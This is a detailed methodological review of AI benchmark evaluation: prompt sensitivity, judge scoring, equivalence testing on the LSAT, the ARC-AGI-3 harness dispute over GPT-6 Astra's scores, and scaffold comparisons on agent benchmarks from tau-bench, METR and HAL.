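The MATH row shows that a judge isn't necessary, because a rule that recognises equivalent expressions gives equally stable rankings. On GPQA Diamond, the ranking of the four open models remained unstable even with the judge. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.90 there, but that figure includes the three closed models, and a wider spread of ability raises a correlation. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so sampling error may also explain some of the changes in rank.

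The improvement also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, which averaged 37% with a standard deviation of 14 pp under conventional scoring and 56% with a standard deviation of 2 pp under the judge. So at least some of the sensitivity that researchers measured in that generation of models came from how they obtained and scored the answers.

However, on the multiple-choice benchmarks, the two methods differ in more than scoring. The conventional method uses the model's probabilities before it has written anything, while the judge grades a written reply. This evidence is therefore less direct than Karmakar and Chatterjee's rescoring of identical replies. It also doesn't account for the results of Sclar and colleagues, who mostly compared the probabilities of the valid options. With that method, an answer can't be missed because it is oddly phrased, so the layout must have changed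 the model's probabilities. Those results don't show whether the same models would have written different answers if allowed to reply freely.

There is also direct evidence that the correctness of written answers changes with the prompt. Hua and colleagues had three students grade one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The result was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. The model ran without random sampling, so most of the differences between templates should come from the prompts, though the MATH templates also used different solved examples. The researchers take the results as evidence of stability, which is fair for average scores. Their agreement figure for GPQA Diamond implies that two randomly chosen templates gave different results on at most 16%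 of the questions, but that is still a substantial share for anyone who wants to know which questions a model can answer.

One can also argue that the scoring rule is part of the condition. If a new prompt lowers a score by 60 points because the scorer can't parse the replies, the two conditions don't give equivalent scores. The reply format can also be a real error by the model. If a company's software accepts only a single letter, a model that writes a paragraph has failed at the company's task, and a judge that accepts both forms would miss this failure.

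Judge models also make mistakes. In Hua and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with the students' majority verdict with a kappa of 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students agreed no better among themselves. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini changed the average scores on ARC-Challenge by less than 1 pp. Judge errors have little effect on a comparison if they are equally common under both conditions, but they can bias it if they are not. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers when they are short and 4% when they are long, then for a model that is right 80% of the time, switching from a prompt that produces short answers to one that produces long answers would lower the measured score by 2.4 pp. That would exceed a 2 pp margin even though the model's accuracy had not changed.

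The dispute is therefore partly about what people want to measure. Someone testing whether a model can solve a problem should not count a parsing failure against it, but someone checking whether two published scores are comparable has to count it. An evaluator can serve both purposes by keeping the full replies, scoring them again with another rule, and having people grade a sample from each condition to check whether the scorer's errors depend on the prompt.

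### Three prompts on the law school test

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) is one of the few studies to test whether scores stay equivalent when the prompt changes. The LSAT is the multiple-choice admission test for American law schools, with questions on logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Ku tested eight *reasoning models*, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Two were small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

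Each model answered 1,037 questions from ten past tests under three prompts. The minimal prompt asked for the answer. The structured prompt told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a five-step method. The constrained prompt required only a single letter. A parser extracted the chosen letter from the longer replies.

Ku first used Cochran's Q, which tests whether the share of correct answers differs among three or more conditions on the same items. He then ran nine TOST equivalence tests per model, comparing each pair of prompts on the whole set and on each of the two question types, with a margin of ±2 percentage points.

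| Model | Minimal | Structured | Constrained | p for a difference | Equivalence tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.627 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.895 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 0.169 | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 0.834 | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 0.528 | 5 of 9 |
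| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 0.967 | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0.674 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0.617 | 0 of 9 |

The counts in the last column come from Ku's summary. His detailed results add up to fewer passes for five of the models, including 8 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the detailed results, the five best models pass all three tests on the full set of questions, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

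No model shows a significant overall difference, but the two small models fail every equivalence test, so their results are undetermined. Ku doesn't report how many items changed between prompts. When he shuffled the answer options in another experiment, results changed on 30% of the items for the 7B model and 25% for the 8B model, far more than the roughly 15% that a 2 pp margin allows with 1,037 items. If the prompts changed as many items as the shuffling did, Ku would have needed 5,000 to 6,500 items for a good chance of showing equivalence.

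Much of this is probably random variation. When Ku collected five replies per question from the small models, all five agreed on only 35% and 45% of questions. Averaging several replies per question would have reduced this variation.

Chance differences between prompts can easily look like real effects when the question set is small. On the 77 questions of the April 2025 test, the 8B model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). On the larger set, its scores differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

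The larger set also contains a possible exception. On logical reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.1% with the minimal prompt and 97.5% with the structured one, an increase from about 6 errors to 16 (p = 0.009 across the three prompts). Ku calls this the only exception among the question types, but Kimi K2 Thinking also did worse on logical reasoning with the structured prompt (p = 0.046). Neither result would remain significant after correction for the 16 tests by question type, but both are in the same direction, so the structured prompt may slightly lower scores.

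### Little room to change near 98%

A model that scores 98.8% can't gain 2 percentage points, so it automatically passes the half of the equivalence test that checks for a gain that large. The other half, which checks for a loss, is also easier to pass than it looks. GPT-5 made about 12 errors with the minimal prompt and about 15 with the structured one. Even if it had failed completely different questions each time, only 27 items would have changed, and the 90% interval would still have fitted inside the margin. The overall scores of all five of the best models were so high and so close across prompts that they were certain to pass on the full set, whichever questions they failed.

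The margin is also generous in terms of errors, since a fall of 2 pp would take GPT-5 from about 12 errors to 33.

But the questions are hard enough to detect a drop in scores, as another of Ku's experiments shows. When he switched off the reasoning phase, GPT-5 dropped from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 95.4%. GPT-5 missed 38 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 3 it had previously missed. The prompts caused no drop of this size, so the finding that these models' scores are equivalent within 2 percentage points on these questions is sound.

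The small models' average scores changed by no more than 1.5 pp, although they could have risen or fallen much further. If changing the prompt affected about as many items as shuffling the options did, the true shift could be as large as about 4 pp, but not the 20 points or more that Sclar and colleagues sometimes found.

The objection is much stronger when the result is applied to other tests. A prompt can only change the result on items that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and the best models had very few of these. On a test where they score 50%, the same three prompts might have a larger effect. The 1,037 questions may also have been in the models' training data, since the tests are older than the models, and a memorised answer is unlikely to depend on the instructions. Ku points out that scores were similar on the April 2025 test, which came after the models' training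 data ended, but with 77 questions a single error changes the score by 1.3 pp.

The choice of prompts matters as well. Asking an older model for a single letter prevented it from working through the problem, and telling it to think step by step helped. Reasoning models work through the problem before they reply under either instruction, which may be why neither made much difference. Ku also kept the question text and option layout the same under all three prompts, so his result doesn't contradict the fall of about 5 percentage points that Faghih and colleagues found when they reworded grade-school maths problems.

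### Other recent results

Later models seem to depend less on carefully chosen examples and exact punctuation, but they are still sensitive to prompts. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that this sensitivity now takes other forms, such as dependence on the requested output format, what the prompt implies about grading, and the available tools.

Two 2026 papers include a rewording check and find little change. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tried five paraphrases of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a question, on a small model trained to reason about maths. Accuracy on MATH-500 changed "only modestly". This model's accuracy had more room to change than GPT-5's on the LSAT, but the check covered only one model and 500 problems. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies what models choose to attend to first in decision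 problems. It compared 262 prompts with paraphrases that two judge models had approved, and found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models. The paper notes that this doesn't show that arbitrary rewording has no effect. Without an equivalence margin, the result doesn't establish equivalence for the tested paraphrases either.

Results for judge models are less reassuring. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests vision-language models that score recorded attempts at a task, and finds that paraphrasing the task instruction shifts their scores. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more stable but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less stable, and within a model family larger models tended to be more sensitive. This is the clearest contrast with the LSAT result, possibly because a multiple-choice question has one right answer that reasoning can lead back to, while a score on a scale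 leaves room for many defensible values.

Tests of a model's behavior have the same problem, because they often have no single correct reply. In a five-day project in 2026, researchers applied 26 kinds of variation, from typing errors to changes of tone, to tests of honesty, willingness to persuade and sycophancy. They ran 14 models of widely differing ability and used judge models to score the replies. Most results were inconsistent. More capable models were not clearly more stable, and changes of tone or framing did not clearly have larger effects than typing errors.

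The design was unlikely to detect moderate effects. The honesty and persuasion tests each used two base prompts, with four replies per variation, so each variation's score rests on eight yes-or-no verdicts. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error of such a score is about 18 percentage points. Many models also scored near 0% or 100% on the original prompts, so their scores had little room to move in one direction, as with GPT-5 on the LSAT.

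The sycophancy test, which used three base prompts and a continuous score, gave clearer results. For almost all models, varying the prompt changed the score more than repeating the original did. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, though a few older Llama models account for much of that pattern. However, a hypothetical question is arguably a different question, so a model that answers it differently may be responding to its meaning and not just its wording. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the two versions should give the same score before testing whether they do.

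## Whether tools and harnesses belong to the test or to the system tested

Rewording a question usually leaves the task unchanged. Giving the model a tool may not, because the tool can do part of the task. An evaluator who wants to know whether scores with and without a tool are equivalent therefore has to consider this argument:

1. An equivalence test assumes that both conditions measure the same ability.
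2. Some tools do part of the work that the test is supposed to measure.
3. With such a tool, the score reflects a different ability, namely what the model and the tool can do together.
4. A score difference after adding the tool may therefore be a correct reading and not an error.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, because whether a tool does the work being measured depends on what the test is for. The conclusion includes "may" because scores can also rise if the old condition kept the model from using an ability it already had. In the US Navy's maths test, for instance, letting people go back to earlier items would have raised their scores on the computer version without changing what the test measured.

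### A calculator, a search engine and a memory

A pupil who can't multiply will still get 347 × 28 right with a calculator, so an arithmetic exam that allows calculators no longer measures multiplication. In a physics exam, a calculator only spares pupils routine arithmetic, so it makes sense to ask whether scores with and without it are equivalent.

Equal scores with and without a tool don't prove that the same ability produced them. If a class scores 99% on an arithmetic exam both with and without calculators, the scores pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 percentage points. But the next class may not be able to multiply at all, and its scores with calculators wouldn't reveal this. Estimating how well someone who lacks the ability would score with the tool is more informative. On the arithmetic exam, such a person would get nearly full marks with a calculator.

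Web search in a knowledge test is less clear-cut. A model that doesn't know when a minor painter was born can look it up, but it still has to write a sensible query and recognise a reliable page, so the score measures research instead of recall. A company that sells a research assistant would want that score, but it wouldn't be much use to someone who plans to run the model offline.

Memory is even harder to classify. In a game with unknown rules, where each move reveals something about them, a player who presses keys at random gains nothing from remembering earlier moves. Memory only preserves what the player has worked out, whereas a calculator supplies the solution, which suggests that taking memory away obstructs the player. But choosing what to remember is also a skill, and a harness that makes this choice does that part of the work for the player.

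### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Evaluators had this disagreement over ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

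The score measures how few actions a player needs. If the median person who completed a level took h actions and the model took a actions, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)².

A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Models that beat the human baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a model that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

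Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. But a model that forgets a rule has to use more actions to rediscover it, and if it takes twice as many as a person, it loses three quarters of the score for that level.

The foundation divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Scores on the official leaderboard come from the semi-private set.

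### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it planned to give every model the same short system prompt and no tools. By September 2026 it was using two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, the adapter uses *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts with a condensed version.

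GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored as follows on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 pp |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 pp |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 pp |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 pp |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 pp |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 pp |

The most widely reported figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results for each harness and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap is at least 35.9 percentage points. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run, so the small differences within the Adapter column may be noise. The gap between the harnesses is too large to be noise. Even if each of the 55 games had either jumped from 0 to 100% or stayed the same, the standard error of the 35.9-point difference would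 be only about 6.5 points.

In the bottom row of the table, the Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even though the model did no private reasoning that could be preserved. Preserved reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation, and compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must matter a great deal. Under the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private works things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. Runs with only preserved reasoning or only compaction switched on would help explain these results.

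The two harnesses also caused confusion in the press, where many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. Of the apparent 92-point gain, about 37 points came from comparing scores across harnesses.

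ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote programs to find routes and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

On memory, the same reasoning favours the Provider Adapter, because those people remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize uses the Adapter runs to compare Astra with people, and reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The conditions don't match exactly, though, because the human players got no condensed record of the game so far.

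### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. The company thought GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was implausibly low because the model had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

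The 175,000-character limit can hold at most 42 grids, because each grid has 4,096 cells. People need about 50 actions to complete one of the longer levels in the public games, so a model could lose access to the start of a level before finishing it.

OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, two features the Provider Adapter also uses. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI doesn't give a score for retained reasoning alone, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed. It also set the new limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, but considers this a minor change because its models read each grid cell as one token.

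Both scores come from the same games, so the 25-point gain is a fair estimate of how much the new set-up helped this model. But the new score isn't comparable with the leaderboard scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists that 30.2% as verified, but it comes from a different set of games and a different set-up, so the comparison can't show which model is better.

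There is also no simple way to convert scores between the two sets. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, which is consistent with the public games being easier.

### One neutral harness for every model

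The case for a shared harness is that it removes one explanation for a difference between models' scores. If each provider uses its own software, a model may score higher because its software is better.

ARC Prize also has evidence that a harness can contain much of the solution. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to new games, and that scores obtained with them partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them.

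Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, take the same approach to office work, media tasks and simulated consultations. They ran 14 models through one scaffold, with no model-specific prompts, code or retry rules. They avoided commercial products such as Claude Code because these change between releases. A score from such a product depends partly on the product's engineering, so nobody can reproduce the score after the next update.

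The main objection is that using the same harness for every model can still favour some of them. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task. A harness that discards this reasoning makes them work in a way they weren't trained for, while a model that writes its reasoning into its visible replies loses much less. According to The Decoder, one point of dispute is whether ARC Prize used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it did, the harness was nominally the same for all models but did not treat them equally.

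ARC Prize's experiment with the hired researchers doesn't answer this objection. The 97.1% result shows only that a model can win through the foundation's connection to the games when someone else has supplied the strategy. The foundation took this as evidence that the connection isn't what limits models. But a model that has to work out the strategy itself may still need to remember its earlier reasoning, which contains no hints about any game.

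Ye and colleagues checked whether their scaffold favours Claude models, whose developer also makes one of the products that inspired it. No model family led on every measure. The scaffold rejected 3.3% of all tool calls as malformed, and three models from other developers had lower rejection rates than either Claude model. This is evidence that the tools' format suits more than one family. But a model can still make well-formed calls after losing track of its plan, so low rejection rates can't show that a scaffold lets every model perform at its best. Testing that would also require running the models in their own harnesses.

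### Each provider's own settings

OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use the same settings as its products. Retained reasoning and compaction are both standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. A score obtained without them describes a system that few users of those products will encounter, and may badly underestimate what the model can do. This matters both for judging whether a model is dangerous and for deciding whether to buy it.

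François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

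This distinction works well for retained reasoning, which is not specific to games. It is harder to apply when a provider improves its general settings while watching its benchmark scores. The provider profits from a high score, but it also chooses the test conditions and can try several. TNW cites two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call it "benchmaxxing" to rerun evaluations under different conditions until the score improves.

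Compaction is also a problem if the provider's software condenses the conversation out of the evaluator's sight, because she can't tell how much the model itself contributed to selecting what was kept. Under the Standard harness, the model itself has to select what to write down, and she can read its notes.

It also isn't obvious who counts as a typical user. ChatGPT users get both settings automatically. Developers who build their own software get them only if they use OpenAI's newer interface and switch the features on, and OpenAI still has to advise them against using the older one. The Standard harness may be the more realistic test for developers who haven't followed that advice.

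### Scoring the model and its harness together

A third position is that nobody should expect a benchmark score to describe the model alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the model and the harness together produce every score. People read a score as describing the model, progress in the field, or the complete agent, but only the last reading is well defined.

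Treating each combination of model and harness as a separate agent avoids having to decide whether memory belongs to the test or to the model. Astra with the Standard harness and Astra with the Provider Adapter are then different agents, so their scores of 62.7% and 99.9% don't conflict. A company that plans to deploy one of these agents can use that agent's score directly.

However, the foundation has also released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. Judged as a complete agent, it is the best possible player of those games, and the model inside it makes no difference. Readers can't tell from a combined score for model and harness whether it reflects replayed moves or real ability, and a company can't use that score to predict how its harness will perform with a different model.

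Zhang and colleagues anticipate this. They accept that an agent's users care about the whole, but insist that anyone who compares models has to isolate the model's contribution. They ask developers to publish a description of the harness, including its tools, its memory and its rules for retrying. Evaluators should then either run all the models in one specified harness or test every model in every harness. The smallest such design has two models and two harnesses. (In their own coding experiment, changing the harness moved scores more than changing the model did.)

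Disclosure would expose the replay trick immediately, but it wouldn't show how much of an ordinary score comes from the harness. Testing every combination can show this, but only for the harnesses in the experiment. The harness will look unimportant if the experiment compares two nearly identical ones, and decisive if it includes a deliberately poor one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure how different two harnesses are, and that disclosure may not stop developers from picking the harness that makes their system look best.

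### Matching the statistical test to the claim

None of the three positions is right for every purpose, and each leads to a different claim about the scores:

| Change | Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| New harness code that passes on the same information and offers the same tools | Old and new scores are interchangeable | Two-sided equivalence |
| A standard harness in place of a provider's own settings | The standard harness doesn't hold the model back | Non-inferiority |
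| A calculator in an arithmetic exam, or a code interpreter in ARC-AGI-3 | The two scores describe different abilities | No equivalence claim |

The first row covers changes meant to be neutral, such as moving a benchmark to new servers, so a rise in scores is as much a problem as a fall.

The second row requires a separate test for each provider's models, since a harness can suit one provider's models and hold back another's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25 points lower with the official harness on the public games, and Astra scored 36 points lower with the Standard harness on the semi-private ones at maximum effort. Both gaps are wider than any sensible equivalence margin, so the standard harness fails if the aim is to measure what these models can do with their normal memory.

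Passing such a test would take more data than one run on 55 games usually provides. If the two harnesses are equally good and the margin is 5 percentage points, the test has 80% power only when the standard deviation of the differences between games is below about 15 points. Scores on a single game can jump from 0% to nearly 100%, so the evaluator would probably have to average several runs of each game or use many more games.

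Evaluators can still report a difference in cases covered by the third row. It can be useful to know that a code interpreter adds 30 points, as long as nobody treats the higher score as a correction of the lower one. An equivalence test would add nothing, because one ability can't substitute for the other even if the scores fall within the margin.

ARC Prize's two harnesses could fall under either the second or the third row. If the benchmark measures how efficiently a model learns a new game, a harness that discards the model's reasoning is a fault in the test. If it also measures whether the model can decide what to write down, the Adapter removes part of the task. ARC Prize now takes the second view, saying the two harnesses measure different things and reporting their results separately. This is consistent, but it means neither score can replace the other.

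An evaluator should write down which ability she wants to measure, and which tools belong to it, before she sees any scores. Otherwise, when different tools change the score, she can choose whichever explanation she prefers, either dismissing the difference because the tools changed the ability being tested or accepting it because they removed an unfair handicap.

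## Comparisons of scaffolds and tool interfaces on agent tasks

On agent tasks, such as repairing a program or handling a refund, a model takes many steps, and the scaffold determines what the model sees and can do at each step. Testing whether two scaffolds give equivalent scores makes sense when they offer the same tools and information. Researchers have compared scaffolds many times, but often on few tasks, and some of the comparisons changed other things besides the scaffold.

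### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison uses the same model version, tasks, tools and scoring program under both scaffolds, and the same limits on tokens, time and machine resources. Equal limits can still favour one scaffold, because a scaffold that uses three times as many tokens per step will reach the token limit in fewer steps. An evaluator can check for this by raising the limit and seeing whether the score changes.

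Machine resources need the same check. If a program needs 4 GB of memory to build and the test machine allows 2 GB, the build crashes and the scorer records a failure. A scaffold that runs several helper agents at once will reach such a limit sooner than one that works step by step.

Faults in the surrounding software can also look like scaffold effects. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, describe a run in which a server received the name of a password variable instead of the password because of a configuration error, and refused every request. The run's cost and partial score looked ordinary, and the agent mentioned the problem only in its closing message. In one of the two conditions they compared, this one faulty configuration raised the share of money spent on failed runs from 12.9% to over 40%.

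Each task also needs several runs. Suppose a model solves a task 80% of the time with scaffold A and 50% of the time with scaffold B. With one run each, only A succeeds in 40% of cases, only B succeeds in 10%, and the results match in the other 50%. If both scaffolds solved the task half the time, A alone would still succeed in 25% of cases. A different result on one task is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the scaffolds. This chance variation averages out over thousands of tasks, but agent tests often have fewer than 100.

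### Fifteen tasks in a simulated shop

The benchmark tau-bench tests customer-service agents, with a language model playing the customer. It comes with four scaffolds, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models through all of them on the same 15 retail tasks, once per task. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
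|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| React | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's result varies by four tasks, or 27 percentage points. Its rank also changes, from a tie with Sonnet under act to last place under react.

The researchers then reran Sonnet with tool-calling without changing anything. It solved 13 tasks instead of 11, even though they had set the model's sampling randomness to zero. If two of the 15 results typically change between identical runs, the number of solved tasks has a standard deviation of about one. With that much noise, the best and worst of four identical scaffolds would differ by about two tasks on average. The observed gaps of three, three and four tasks are larger, but the noise estimate comes from a single rerun.

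The strongest evidence for a real effect is that react came last for all three models. If the four scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come last for all three about one time in 16. Of the 20 results that differ between react and each model's best scaffold, 15 favour the best scaffold. That would be significant (p = 0.04) if the 20 differences were independent, but the models faced the same tasks, and the best and worst scaffolds were chosen after the results were known. No model shows a significant difference on its own, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues present the figures as estimates rather than as a test.

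There are too few tasks for an equivalence test to be useful. The 90% interval for the difference between the two identical Sonnet runs extends from about −1 to 28 percentage points, so the test can't show that two runs of the same scaffold are equivalent, even with a margin of ±20 points.

### METR's check of its default scaffolds

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds for these measurements, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before each action, one helper agent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals.

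In February 2026 METR compared ReAct with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for GPT-5. It did this to test sceptics' objection that commercial coding products would do better because their makers have tuned them for their own models. If so, METR's figures would underestimate what the models can do.

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

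METR gave each model the same token budget under both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code still seemed to be improving near the limit, so METR ran it again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts, but only for tasks on which the commercial products did much worse. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. This check could only help the commercial products, which makes the finding that they weren't better more convincing.

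The choice of default scaffold may have biased the comparison in the other direction. METR used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, the scaffold with which each model had done better in preliminary measurements. When an evaluator compares the better of two scaffolds with a single alternative, luck in the earlier measurements can favour the selected scaffold.

Some transcripts contain failures that may explain why the commercial products had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In several runs of one task, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its limited queries on a script that failed to print the answers. People usually check on these products during a task, but METR's tasks run without human input.

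### Whether "not better" means equivalent

The bootstrap percentages can't show equivalence, because they don't show how precise the comparison was. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, the share of bootstrap samples in which one scaffold wins depends only on the observed difference divided by its standard error. Codex won in 14.5% of samples, which means it was about 1.06 standard errors behind. The difference could still be small or large, depending on the size of the standard error.

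Time horizons are best compared as ratios, so d here is the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose its standard error was either 0.1 or 0.4. These values are invented, but both fit METR's percentages. The 90% intervals for the ratio of the two time horizons would be:

| Standard error | Codex relative to Triframe | Claude Code relative to ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 to 1.06 | 0.85 to 1.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 to 1.26 | 0.52 to 1.94 |

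Claude Code and ReAct would be equivalent in the first row under the drug regulators' limits of 0.80 and 1.25. In the second row, Claude Code could nearly double the time horizon or nearly halve it. A share of almost exactly 50% is not by itself strong evidence that two scaffolds are the same, because a very noisy comparison can produce it too.

But METR asked only whether its default scaffolds hold models back, which is a narrower question than equivalence and calls for a non-inferiority test. The evidence that they don't is stronger for GPT-5 than for Opus 4.5, because Codex did worse than the default scaffold. At either standard error, the upper end of the interval is much lower for Codex than for Claude Code.

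METR concludes that using the commercial products "doesn't make a huge difference" to the time horizon. That is a fair reading, but a weaker claim than saying the scores are interchangeable. It also applies only to these two models. METR chose GPT-5 to allow a direct comparison with Triframe, and acknowledges that GPT-5-Codex, a version made for Codex, might do much better in Codex.

### Gaps too large to be chance

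The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) reports the accuracy and cost of models on several agent benchmarks, often with two or more scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite its results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repair tasks, in their paper on disclosing the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold for software work, and 34% with HAL's general scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 percentage points.

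Fifty tasks are enough to establish effects of this size, but not to measure them precisely. Even if the two scaffolds had solved sets of tasks that overlapped as little as Sonnet's scores allow, the 95% interval for the gap between its scores would run from about 8 to 60 points.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL data for 18 models. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold made for the benchmark consistently beat HAL's general scaffold, while on GAIA, a test of general assistants, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because Claude Code can be much better than HAL's general scaffold and no better than METR's ReAct loop.

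Most of these comparisons use HAL's general scaffold as the baseline. This scaffold is unusual because the model must write Python code for every action, even searching the web. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a different baseline would change how good the other scaffolds look.

They also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than models do, after controlling for the benchmark and the cost of each run. But better models often cost more, so controlling for cost probably removes part of the difference between models.

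In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the harness, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with nine harnesses on 23 benchmarks. Average correctness ranged from about 0.42 to 0.77 across harnesses. That difference of about 35 percentage points would matter to almost anyone using the scores, although the researchers describe it as limited because measures such as planning and tool use varied even more.

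### Tool descriptions or a command line

Scaffolds also differ in how they connect the model to its tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for an outside service to describe its operations to a model. Many scaffolds send all of these descriptions with every request, which uses tokens. The alternative is to give the model a command line and rely on what it learned about ordinary programs in training. Practitioners have estimated that MCP costs 3 to 35 times as much as this alternative.

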